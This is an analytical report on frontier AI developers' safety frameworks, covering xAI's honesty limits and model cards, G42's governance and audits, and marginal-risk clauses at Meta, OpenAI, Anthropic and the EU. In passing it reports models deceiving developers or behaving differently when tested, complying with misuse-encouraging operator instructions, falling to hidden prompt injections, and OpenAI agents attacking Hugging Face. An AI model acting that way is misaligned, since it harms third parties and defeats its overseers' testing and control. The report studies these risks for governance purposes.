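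Grok 4 scored 43% on a modified version of MASK, not far below the limit, and Grok 4.20 improved to 27%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is a little harsh, since developers would find it harder to supervise a model that readily lies. But MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie when someone gives it a reason to. A model that deceived its developers to pursue its own aims could still do well, especially if it recognised that it was being tested, a problem xAI acknowledges in its framework.

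A better honesty score can also come with worse behaviour elsewhere. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may have become more honest because it followed instructions better, and gives the same reason for a worse result in its automated safety audit. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. The framework's limits cover the honesty score but not this audit result.

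By July 2026, xAI no longer treated the limit as binding. In the Grok 4.5 card, it calls its MASK result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The card reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, but on a regraded version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so the fall from 27% is weak evidence that the model became more honest.

### What xAI published with each model

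xAI's disclosure became much more prompt after Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the model's release and the same day as the new framework. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the Grok 4.1 card both carry the release dates that Longterm Wiki gives for those models. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is also dated on the day of release, 12 August.

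The later cards contain more tests of hacking and of attempts to get around safeguards. xAI gave outside testers an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they confirmed its own findings on hacking, but it doesn't name them or publish their reports. In April, outsiders had tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming, again without published results.

The Grok 4.6 card omits some of the most informative tests in the Grok 4.20 card: an audit of whether the model would sabotage its operator, a test of manipulation and two tests of agents. It omits them even though the June framework names manipulation and loss of control among its four main risks. Grok 4.20 had done worse than Grok 4.1 on both agent tests. It carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, which include fraud and cybercrime, compared with 14% or less for Grok 4.1. Attackers who hid instructions in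 the material an agent was reading succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5% or less. The settings may have differed between the Grok 4.1 and 4.20 cards, but xAI should have kept reporting these figures after seeing such increases.

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI states that the model's dangerous biological and chemical knowledge is below the safety thresholds in its framework, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". This is the card's most important claim, but outsiders cannot check it because the June framework gives no such thresholds. It refers to risk tiers, safety margins and acceptance criteria without specifying where any of them lie (xAI, 2026). xAI may keep the figures in an internal document, but outsiders have nothing to compare with the model's 67.4% on the virology test, which is three times the expert score in the February draft. The claim also concerns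 people with training, whereas many rivals worry most about help for novices.

Some results are hard to interpret even without a threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on WMDP's biology questions. xAI said in July that it ran the test with safeguards on, but said in August that it ran the biology tests with safeguards off unless it stated otherwise. The score shows that the safeguards did little to hide what the model knows if they were on, but measures only knowledge if they were off. In April, xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than the human baseline on questions about genetic cloning, but its own table gives the model 67% and humans 60%.

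xAI also reports progress on automating AI research, which several rivals treat as a danger. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours looking for ways to run itself faster. It worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses. The gains were small, at 1.5% and 3.1% for two stages of producing an answer, and the company presents them as a benefit. Its June framework doesn't list automated research as a main risk, so better results wouldn't clearly trigger any duty.

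### The case for short rules with numbers

xAI's August 2025 limits had a real advantage over vaguer rules. Anyone can see that 43% is below 50%, while two experts could easily disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", OpenAI's phrase. xAI also named the subjects its filters should block in more detail than a general promise to prevent misuse would require. It had help from SecureBio, the RAND research institute and others.

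A short framework may also be easier to follow. An engineer can check two limits before every release but might overlook a duty in a 60-page framework. A company that promises less also has fewer reasons to make exceptions. xAI did report MASK results for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, and both models met the limit.

xAI was less careful with the other limit, the 1-in-20 rule. In a later edit, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't say whether Grok 4 had met it. Both limits were precise, but they measured refusals and lying, so neither could have shown that a model had become dangerous. In June 2026, xAI replaced them with less precise general descriptions of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

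### Capability and duties side by side

The clearest measure of xAI's general progress in 2026 is GDPval-AA, a test in which the company Artificial Analysis has models produce professional work, such as reports and financial analyses, and compares the results in pairs. Grok 4.3 scored 1085, Grok 4.5 scored 1526 and Grok 4.6 scored 1753. Among the eleven models that xAI lists, only Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 1849. The scores work like chess ratings, and by the usual chess formula Grok 4.6 would win about 98% of comparisons with Grok 4.3, while Opus 5 would win about 63% of comparisons with Grok 4.6.

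| Model | Release or card date | Virology test | GDPval-AA | Numerical limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | – | – | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 55% | – | None |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | – | – | Two |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 54% | – | Two |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 65.5% | 1526 | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% | 1753 | None |

xAI wasn't at the frontier in everything. Grok 4.6 completed 31.9% of the very long programming tasks in SWE-Marathon, while Opus 5 completed 50%. On CyberGym, however, it scored 79.7%, within four points of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The virology scores also show that xAI had a strong model much earlier. Grok 4's 55% was far above the 35.4% that the best models had reached in January 2025, when xAI was about to publish its draft.

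Some of xAI's duties grew. In August 2025 it relied on its models' ordinary refusals to prevent hacking, because outside tests had found the models less skilled than a human professional. By June 2026 xAI accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help and described filters, monitoring and training against such requests. It now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Its security plans also cover state-sponsored thieves, while earlier versions aimed to stop only a motivated non-state actor.

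Other promises became weaker. In the draft, xAI said that in an emergency it "would immediately notify" the police and would shut down a system if keeping it running made a catastrophe materially more likely. From August 2025 it said only that it "may" do these things. The draft called them potential steps, so they were never firm commitments, but weakening them was still the wrong change for a company with stronger models.

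The timing of xAI's revisions is at least as consistent with outside pressure as with rising model capability. The draft appeared on the day of the Seoul deadline, xAI says the December version complies with a new California law, and the June version takes much of its terminology from an EU code. Only the August version was not tied to an outside deadline, law or code, but it followed a broken promise and public criticism over Grok 4.

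The two series therefore support proportionality only in part. As Grok improved, xAI published its results sooner, tested more kinds of attack and added safeguards against hacking. But no version of the framework set a binding limit on dangerous capability, and the two limits it did set had been dropped by the time Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out. xAI's strongest models went through more procedure than Grok 4 had, but their release did not depend on any condition that an outsider could check.

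## G42's fuller framework and the case for building safety processes early

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, wrote a full set of safety duties before it had any model likely to need them, whereas xAI set only a few limits and its models outgrew them. G42's own language models include Jais, which it trains for Arabic, and SaferAI didn't count G42 among the five most capable developers. Yet G42's February 2025 framework contains all nine elements that METR looks for, and G42 promised to have outsiders review it every year.

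### G42's thresholds and levels

In the passages METR quotes, a model reaches G42's biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it could help design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It reaches the hacking threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage.

G42 pairs these thresholds with four levels of safeguards.

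| Level | What deployment safeguards should withstand | What security should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary misuse | Nothing beyond ordinary threats |
| 2 | A determined user seeking weapons advice or automated attacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups |
| 3 | Sophisticated attempts to get around the safeguards | Concerted attempts at theft with state support |
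| 4 | Concerted attempts with state support | Concerted attempts at theft with state support |

Under its framework, G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't achieve the deployment level the model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't achieve the security level. Cohere and Naver make no equivalent promise to pause development.

Levels 3 and 4 of G42's framework have no trigger yet. G42 says it will update the framework once a model reaches an existing threshold, defining a higher threshold that requires level 3. Even this unusually full framework therefore contains a deferred commitment. The security goals for levels 3 and 4 are also almost identical, and level 2 already covers state-sponsored thieves, so an engineer could easily struggle to tell which level the company had reached.

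G42's testing rule works well for a company whose models trail the frontier. The company first runs simple benchmarks, and if its model scores lower than an outside model that testers have found to be "definitively below" a threshold, it presumes its own model is below too. Otherwise, it evaluates the model in depth and tries to elicit its full ability. It may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which is sensible because a model may answer a request in one language that it refuses in another.

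However, G42 doesn't say how much lower the score must be. If the outside model gets 41 out of 100 questions right and G42's gets 40, the difference could easily be due to chance. A required gap of 15 points would make the presumption much safer and be easy to add.

A Frontier AI Governance Board of four officials reviews G42's most capable models for compliance, investigates reported breaches and plans for incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42 25% on whether it has an executive in charge of risk, because G42 mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

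### Looking for the annual review

G42 has described its annual outside review in different ways. In the framework, the review is meant to "ensure adequacy" and compare G42's practices with industry standards. In its press release, G42 (2025) presented the annual reviews as a check on compliance. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published that October, G42 promised annual "external governance audits", also to ensure compliance.

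The wording matters because a compliance review checks whether a company does what it promised, while an adequacy review checks whether the promises and their implementation are good enough to control the risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) identifies G42 and Anthropic as the companies that have committed to compliance reviews. Anthropic made the clearer promise, stating that its review would cover procedural compliance and not substantive outcomes.

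There is no public evidence that G42's first review took place on time. In its October report, eight months after publishing the framework, G42 still described the audits in the future tense and named no auditor. It promised more detail on later pages, but wrote there only that efforts to incorporate external audits are under way. The first year ended in early February 2026. A 7 February copy of G42's *Publications* page lists the framework, the October report and two papers on other subjects, but no review. G42 had never promised to publish the findings, so a review may have happened in private, or it may have been slightly late.

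The October report describes some real activity, although G42 is the only source for it. G42 says 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training in AI risks and ethics, an outside company runs an anonymous hotline, and a new repository tracks every model from the design stage. But G42 gives no results for any model against either threshold. It says more about tests that suit its business, such as AraGen, which scores Arabic answers on six qualities including correctness and harmlessness, and MEDIC, which assesses medical models.

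G42 has also overstated the framework's scope. In October it said the thresholds covered "autonomous decision-making risks", but its own summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

### What a compliance review can show

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including consultants, law firms and security auditors. They rate the four largest accounting firms highly for risk management, compliance work and handling secrets, but those firms know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the models well but have never done a compliance review. A company could hire one of each, though that complicates the contracts and can make it unclear who is responsible for the findings.

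What the reviewers can conclude depends heavily on what the company lets them see. Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
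| Public disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| If the company fails | No delays | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

G42 says when the external review will happen, but not who will do it or what they must examine. An accounting firm could read the framework and confirm from an organisation chart that the Governance Board exists, and G42 could reasonably call that an external review. A reviewer might also need to read the Board's minutes to find out whether it had ever met.

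In a more thorough review, the reviewer turns each promise into something that can be checked. For G42's rule about comparing its models with weaker or stronger ones, the reviewer could ask for the benchmark scores, the name of the outside model and the date someone approved the comparison. If the approval came a week after release, G42 broke its rule. If everything is in order, G42 passes, even if the outside model was a poor choice or the two scores were nearly equal. Only an adequacy review would deal with those problems.

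Vague commitments make compliance too easy. G42's Board carries out "routine reviews" of its most capable models, and one review every three years might qualify as routine. Homewood and colleagues warn that vague commitments can turn a compliance review into a box-ticking exercise. They suggest asking reviewers to list any commitment that needs a clearer definition, which would at least show the company what to clarify before the next review.

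Reviewers also depend on employees, who may not want to talk because they fear retaliation, think that speaking up won't change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employees may also lose money if a review delays a valuable model. Private interviews and whistleblower protections help, but a reviewer can't easily tell a company without problems from one whose staff keep quiet about them.

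The reviewer has its own reasons to be lenient, since the company is paying and could hire someone else next year. The problem is worse if the reviewer also sells the company advice. METR and SaferAI understand G42's framework because they helped to develop it, but that makes either an awkward choice to judge it. (People from both organisations are among the authors of the Homewood paper.)

Giving reviewers access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a security review and later used it to expose Capital One's banking data. A company can reduce these risks by recording which files reviewers open and letting them read sensitive documents only on its premises.

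Part of the cost of an outside review is fixed, so even a small review could be too expensive for a startup. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* describes a partial alternative, a team of the company's own auditors who report directly to the board. Internal auditors can watch a company all year and find problems before an outsider arrives, but the public has less reason to believe them. There may also be too few qualified outside auditors. Brundage (2026) argues for more AI auditors and for assurance levels that make clear how much an audit can establish.

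### Why G42 promised so much

G42 had a commercial reason to look trustworthy, because it needed advanced American chips and the US government controls their export. American officials had worried that the technology might leak to China through G42's ties there.

In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. In their joint announcement, the companies said they had worked closely with the American and Emirati governments on an assurance agreement, now signed, that covered compliance with American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

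The safety framework may have helped G42 get the chips, but this can only be inferred. The Commerce Department's announced conditions concerned security and reporting, and an official worried about chip smuggling has no particular need for a biological threshold. But a company that wants a foreign government's trust would naturally adopt the practices of that country's leading AI developers, and a safety framework is easy to adopt.

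This makes G42 a weaker counterexample to minimal compliance than it first appears. G42 was under a lot of pressure from a government whose approval mattered far more to it than a good rating from a watchdog. Its framework may be fuller than Cohere's because the minimum needed to satisfy its audience was higher.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described the October report as "both a milestone and a signal". A framework can be useful even if a company wrote it to impress someone. Once the rule about pausing development exists, an engineer can cite it in an argument with a manager, and a journalist can ask whether the company followed it. The motive mainly affects which promises the company is likely to keep. G42 will probably spend more on the security that American officials inspect than on biological tests that nobody has asked to see.

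The framework's text alone is a poor signal because G42 had help writing it. The promised reviews would be a better signal if G42 published the reviewer's name, the date and the overall result. Publishing these details would reveal nothing sensitive about its models.

### Why starting early can pay

Whatever G42's motives, a developer behind the frontier may have good reasons to build its safety processes before its models need them. Some of the work takes longer than the time available. G42's plan takes a year, with six months for governance, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities, then six for expanding safeguards, monitoring and adversarial testing. The best open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only about four to seven months. G42 is probably much further behind than that, so it had more than enough time if it kept to the plan.

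Suppose a company behind the leaders does no safety preparation until one of them announces a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold. The table compares the time each safety task takes with the time until the company's own model crosses that threshold.

| Job | Months needed | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire testers and write tests | 4 | 2 months early | 14 months early |
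| Build filters and check that they work | 8 | 2 months late | 10 months early |
| Secure the model's weights | 12 | 6 months late | 6 months early |
| Complete a compliance review of the finished system | 15 | 9 months late | 3 months early |

The company that is 18 months behind can wait, but it has little margin. If the leader keeps its model private for five months before announcing it, the follower has only 13 months to prepare. Its security is ready one month early, but its review is two months late. If the security work also takes 50% longer than planned, it finishes five months late.

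The company that is six months behind would have to start its security work six months before the leader reached the threshold. Suppose the finished system costs $300,000 a month to run, and each month a new model is delayed costs $2 million in lost sales. Starting six months sooner adds $1.8 million in running costs. Starting late costs $12 million if the model reaches the threshold on schedule and the company holds it back. Starting early is therefore cheaper on average if the model has more than a 15% chance of reaching the threshold on schedule.

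That calculation applies only to a company that would hold the model back. A company that planned to release it anyway would save the $1.8 million and lose no sales. Early spending on security is therefore a costly signal, and more convincing than a promise to halt.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that even a well-funded leading developer can be unprepared. In December 2025, OpenAI had still not specified safeguards for its Critical threshold. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

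OpenAI deserves credit for the pause, since continuing would have been easier. But some work on a possibly Critical model was already under way without the controls OpenAI now thought necessary.

OpenAI was ready to begin releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the pause, so a company with its security staff and existing systems can plausibly add missing controls when it needs them rather than in advance. A follower with two security engineers would probably need much longer, and if it released open weights, it couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

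Starting early also lets a company form good habits before much money is at stake. When it first applies its rules to a weak model, a failed check delays a product that matters little, and staff can find out who has the authority to stop a release. If it first applies them to a model that could double its revenue, everyone involved has a reason to interpret the rules leniently. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and a model launch could easily bring a shared reward.

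### Why starting early can go wrong

The most obvious objection is cost. A startup that spends $1.8 million on security for a model that never becomes dangerous may have given up several engineers to do it. If investors then lose patience and the company fails, its safety work ends too. The 15% figure above would also be much higher for a company with few sales to lose. If a month's delay cost only $400,000, starting early would save the company money only if the chance were above 75%. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, so governments have a reason to care about preparation even when the company doesn't gain from it.

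Early procedures may also fit the wrong risks. G42 designed its deployment safeguards to keep dangerous abilities from "bad actors", and its security levels to prevent model theft. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed neither a malicious user nor a stolen model. A company that had spent 2025 building what G42 promised would have had good filters and well-protected weights, but perhaps little to contain its own agents.

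In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic gave a related reason for not setting its safeguards for hacking in advance. It thought evidence might show, by the time models reached the relevant level, that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. That view was reasonable at the time, but it left Anthropic with fewer rules to apply when the abilities arrived.

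Finally, paperwork can hide inaction. In its October report, G42 lists 23 initiatives and describes an executive council, two review committees, a central team and a network of "ambassadors" in its business units. The council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much. G42 does not say in the report whether any model had come close to a threshold. Business leaders can also ask for exceptions to G42's general AI policy, so a reviewer would learn more from the list of exceptions than from the organisation chart.

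These objections are weakest for preparations that take a long time and remain useful whichever danger arrives first. Tight control over who can copy a model's weights helps against spies, criminals and dishonest staff. An anonymous hotline can take reports about both biology and hacking risks, and an experienced tester can learn a new test in weeks. A company can put off building a filter for particular biology questions until it knows more about what its model can do, provided it has already hired the people who will build the filter.

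## Rules that judge a model's risk against what rivals have released

A company that hasn't prepared strong safeguards can still argue that releasing its model is acceptable because someone else has already released one just as dangerous. This argument relies on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to existing dangers. It is especially useful to companies that trail the leading developers, because a stronger model than theirs is nearly always available.

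The argument can be sound for a single release. Suppose 100 groups each want to carry out a serious cyberattack, and two would succeed with ordinary tools. A company then publishes the weights of a capable model, and ten succeed. If a second company publishes an equally capable model a month later, the number stays at ten. Withholding the second model would have prevented no attacks and deprived legitimate users of a useful product.

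A model's risk has to be compared with that of models attackers can actually use. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's older GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks, but it still adds risk, because OpenAI can control how people use its model, while Z.ai can't control downloaded copies. An open-weight model can therefore add a lot of risk even if it is months behind the frontier.

The argument also works much better for misuse than for accidents. An attacker with one good model may have no use for a second, but an accident at one company adds to the harm from accidents at others. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the existence of other capable models didn't reduce the harm.

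### What Meta and OpenAI allow

Meta's February 2025 framework, which Meta had updated by June 2026, has the shortest clause. In the passage METR quotes, Meta sets its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta promises to stop development.

The effect of that clause depends on what "frontier AI" means. If it means the technology as a whole, Meta is comparing a world with frontier AI to a world without it, and a rival's release doesn't excuse Meta's own. If it means a single model, the rival's model counts as an alternative. Two companies could then release equally dangerous models in the same week, and neither model would uniquely enable anything.

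OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its biological threshold by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't stop a model from counting as dangerous. But if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

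Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. The conditions, especially the public announcement, do restrain OpenAI, but it can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 10%, the condition that OpenAI stay more protective would, on its own, let it drop to 15%. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

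Under a less noticed passage in the same framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weakly protected model could therefore influence the decision even if OpenAI never invoked the clause on adjustments, and OpenAI would not have to announce it.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting it by August.

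### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the exception in the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader exception in the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

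Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its current policy appears to be version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was the latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* in November. In that version, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research.

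Anthropic now unconditionally promises only what it expects to achieve alone, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It has turned stronger measures, including security against most state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

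| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

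Neither promise covers a situation where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which marginal risk arguments are most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but doesn't promise one.

Anthropic has added some disclosure in return. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also report what it did to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms,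 even if it adds little to the total.

Williams and Freund think this is better than keeping a pledge that Anthropic would not have followed. They argue that the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy doesn't remove that incentive, but it makes Anthropic show more of its reasoning. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their pledges without adding similar reports. Many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the change could easily spread.

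Companies can still pause without a pledge. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both cases are evidence against the idea that competition prevents any company from stopping alone, although a six-week delay is much easier to sustain than an open-ended halt.

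### The EU Code's reference models

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code allows lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer models", which a company identifies by comparing its model with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and there must be no other good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

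The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect more danger from other differences, such as weaker safeguards or new tools.

Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, a company whose model qualifies doesn't have to give independent evaluators access to it. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the company also doesn't have to repeat the full assessment every six months. This is a good version of the marginal risk argument for a follower, because the company has to show that its model is no more dangerous than one that is acceptably safe, not just that an equally dangerous model exists.

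The Code is looser about theft. METR's template exempts a company from protecting a model's weights if anyone can download a more capable model. The reasoning is that nobody would steal a model worse than one they could get for free. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, and each stronger open-weight release exempts more companies. A model that is weaker overall could also be better at biology, which would make it worth stealing.

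| Rule | Compared with | Baseline fixed in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, "uniquely enable" | Other ways of causing the harm | Not stated in the clause |
| OpenAI, biological threshold | Tools available in 2021 | Yes |
| OpenAI, adjusting safeguards | A rival's poorly protected model | No |
| Anthropic, marginal risk analysis | Risks from other developers' models | No |
| EU Code, similarly safe or safer models | An acceptably safe reference model | No, but newer references need a full assessment |
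| EU Code, exemption from weight security | Any downloadable model | No |

### Twenty developers with a small risk each

A risk that is small for each company can be large for all of them together. Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 0.5% chance per year of causing a severe incident. The chance that all twenty avoid one in a given year is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one incident is about 9.5%. Over ten years at the same level of risk, it would be about 63%.

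Assuming the risks are independent works best for accidents. Each of twenty companies could lose control of an agent or let a thief copy a model, and one company avoiding this doesn't protect the others. But adding up the companies' risks overstates the total when the same attacker could use any of their models. If the only danger is one group that needs a capable model and has a 0.5% chance of succeeding with it each year, the yearly risk is 0.5% however many interchangeable models there are.

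Real risk is probably a mixture. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of each developer's 0.5% risk come from its own accidents, and the other 0.3 come from a shared group of attackers who would use whichever model they could get. The chance of at least one incident among the 20 developers is then 1 − (0.998^20 × 0.997), or about 4.2%. That is less than half the original figure, but still more than eight times what any one company would report.

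More models can also help an attacker by giving them more sets of safeguards to try to get past. If each of twenty models had an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that let the attacker through, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. An attacker needs only one weak model, so the total risk may depend more on the most careless company than on the average one. A follower with poor safeguards could add a lot of risk, even if its model is far from the best available.

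### Ten releases, each slightly riskier than the last

Risk can also build up over time if the baseline moves. A rule might let companies release any model whose yearly chance of causing a severe incident is at most one percentage point above that of the riskiest model available. If that model starts at 2%, the next can be 3% and the one after that 4%. After ten such releases, the riskiest model is at 12% without any company having broken the rule.

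The rule gives a very different result if the baseline stays at its starting date or excludes unsafe releases.

| Baseline | Riskiest model allowed after ten releases |
|---|---|
| The riskiest model available at the time | 12% |
| The riskiest model available at the start | 3% |
| The riskiest model available, ignoring any above 5% | 6% |

Under the last baseline, companies can gradually raise their models' risk to 5% and then release a model at 6%. The 6% model doesn't count towards the baseline, so the next model can't exceed 6%.

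A follower wouldn't need the one-point allowance under the moving rule. As long as its models stayed less risky than the riskiest one released by a rival, they would always pass, however dangerous they became.

Open-weight releases make a rise in the baseline especially hard to reverse. If a company finds that its hosted model is too dangerous, it can withdraw the model, which lowers the baseline. But nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so the baseline stays where it is for as long as the model remains useful.

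Both repairs have a drawback. If a model with a 10% risk is already free to download, a rule that ignores it could stop a company from releasing a model with a 7% risk that would add almost no further danger. A fixed date also becomes less realistic every year. By 2030 a small company's modest model might easily give more help than the tools of 2021, and the company would need strong safeguards although its customers could get the same help elsewhere.

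That cost is easier to justify for a rule than for a single decision. Once a company has released a dangerous model openly, others may do little harm by following. But if every company announces beforehand that it will relax its safeguards once a rival does, the first release does more damage and each company has less reason to hold back.

### Whether a small contribution can be wrong

Derek Parfit discussed the moral version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether he died, so a test applied to each act separately would clear them both. Parfit concludes that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

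Parfit makes a related argument about effects too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference made by one press, but after a thousand presses they are all in agony. He thinks each torturer acts wrongly if they know what they are doing together and expect enough of the others to take part.

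Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that we don't have to judge the acts as a group. He argued that if a thousand presses take a victim from comfort to agony, at least one press must change how the victim feels. The torturers don't know which presses do, so each press has some expected harm and is wrong for that reason. Julia Nefsky objected the same year that this may not be true of every case, because pain might get worse overall without getting worse at any single press.

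Kagan's approach applies easily to the twenty developers with independent risks. If one of them withdrew, the yearly chance of an incident would fall from 9.54% to 9.08%. If an incident would kill 100,000 people, that company's participation adds about 450 expected deaths a year. The company could truthfully say that it adds less than half a percentage point of risk, but that would be a poor reason to ignore the risk.

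Parfit and Kagan disagree more about models that are perfect substitutes. If a second model gives attackers nothing new, its expected harm is zero, so Kagan's reasoning gives no grounds to object to it. Both companies may still be acting wrongly on Parfit's view, as the two gunmen are.

The strength of a company's argument about marginal risk depends on timing. The argument is fairly strong if the company releases its model a year after an equally dangerous one became freely downloadable, because it can no longer help to prevent the harm. It is much weaker when two companies are still deciding whether to release, since they could both hold back. Leading companies are often in this second position, while followers more often release after an equally dangerous model is already available.

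### Fixed baselines, shared limits and combined reporting

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". SaferAI also argues that companies should state how much risk they will accept, partly because an explicit limit helps outsiders notice when standards slip.

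Fixed baselines are the easiest remedy, since some companies already use them. Google DeepMind measures additional harm from weapons against a baseline without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic uses the best AI of 2023 in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But these baselines determine only when a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic still let competitors' behaviour influence how they respond once it does, so a fixed threshold needs an equally fixed commitment to safeguards.

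A shared risk limit would cap the total. If the twenty developers had to keep their combined yearly risk to 2%, and their failures were independent, each could have a risk of about 0.1%, a fifth of the original 0.5%. An equal split would allow too little risk for the leaders, whose models are more dangerous, and more than necessary for followers with weak models. If fifteen followers each posed a risk of only 0.02%, the five leaders could have about 0.34% each. Light safeguards would then be proportionate for the followers, because their models would fit within a deliberately set limit on total risk.

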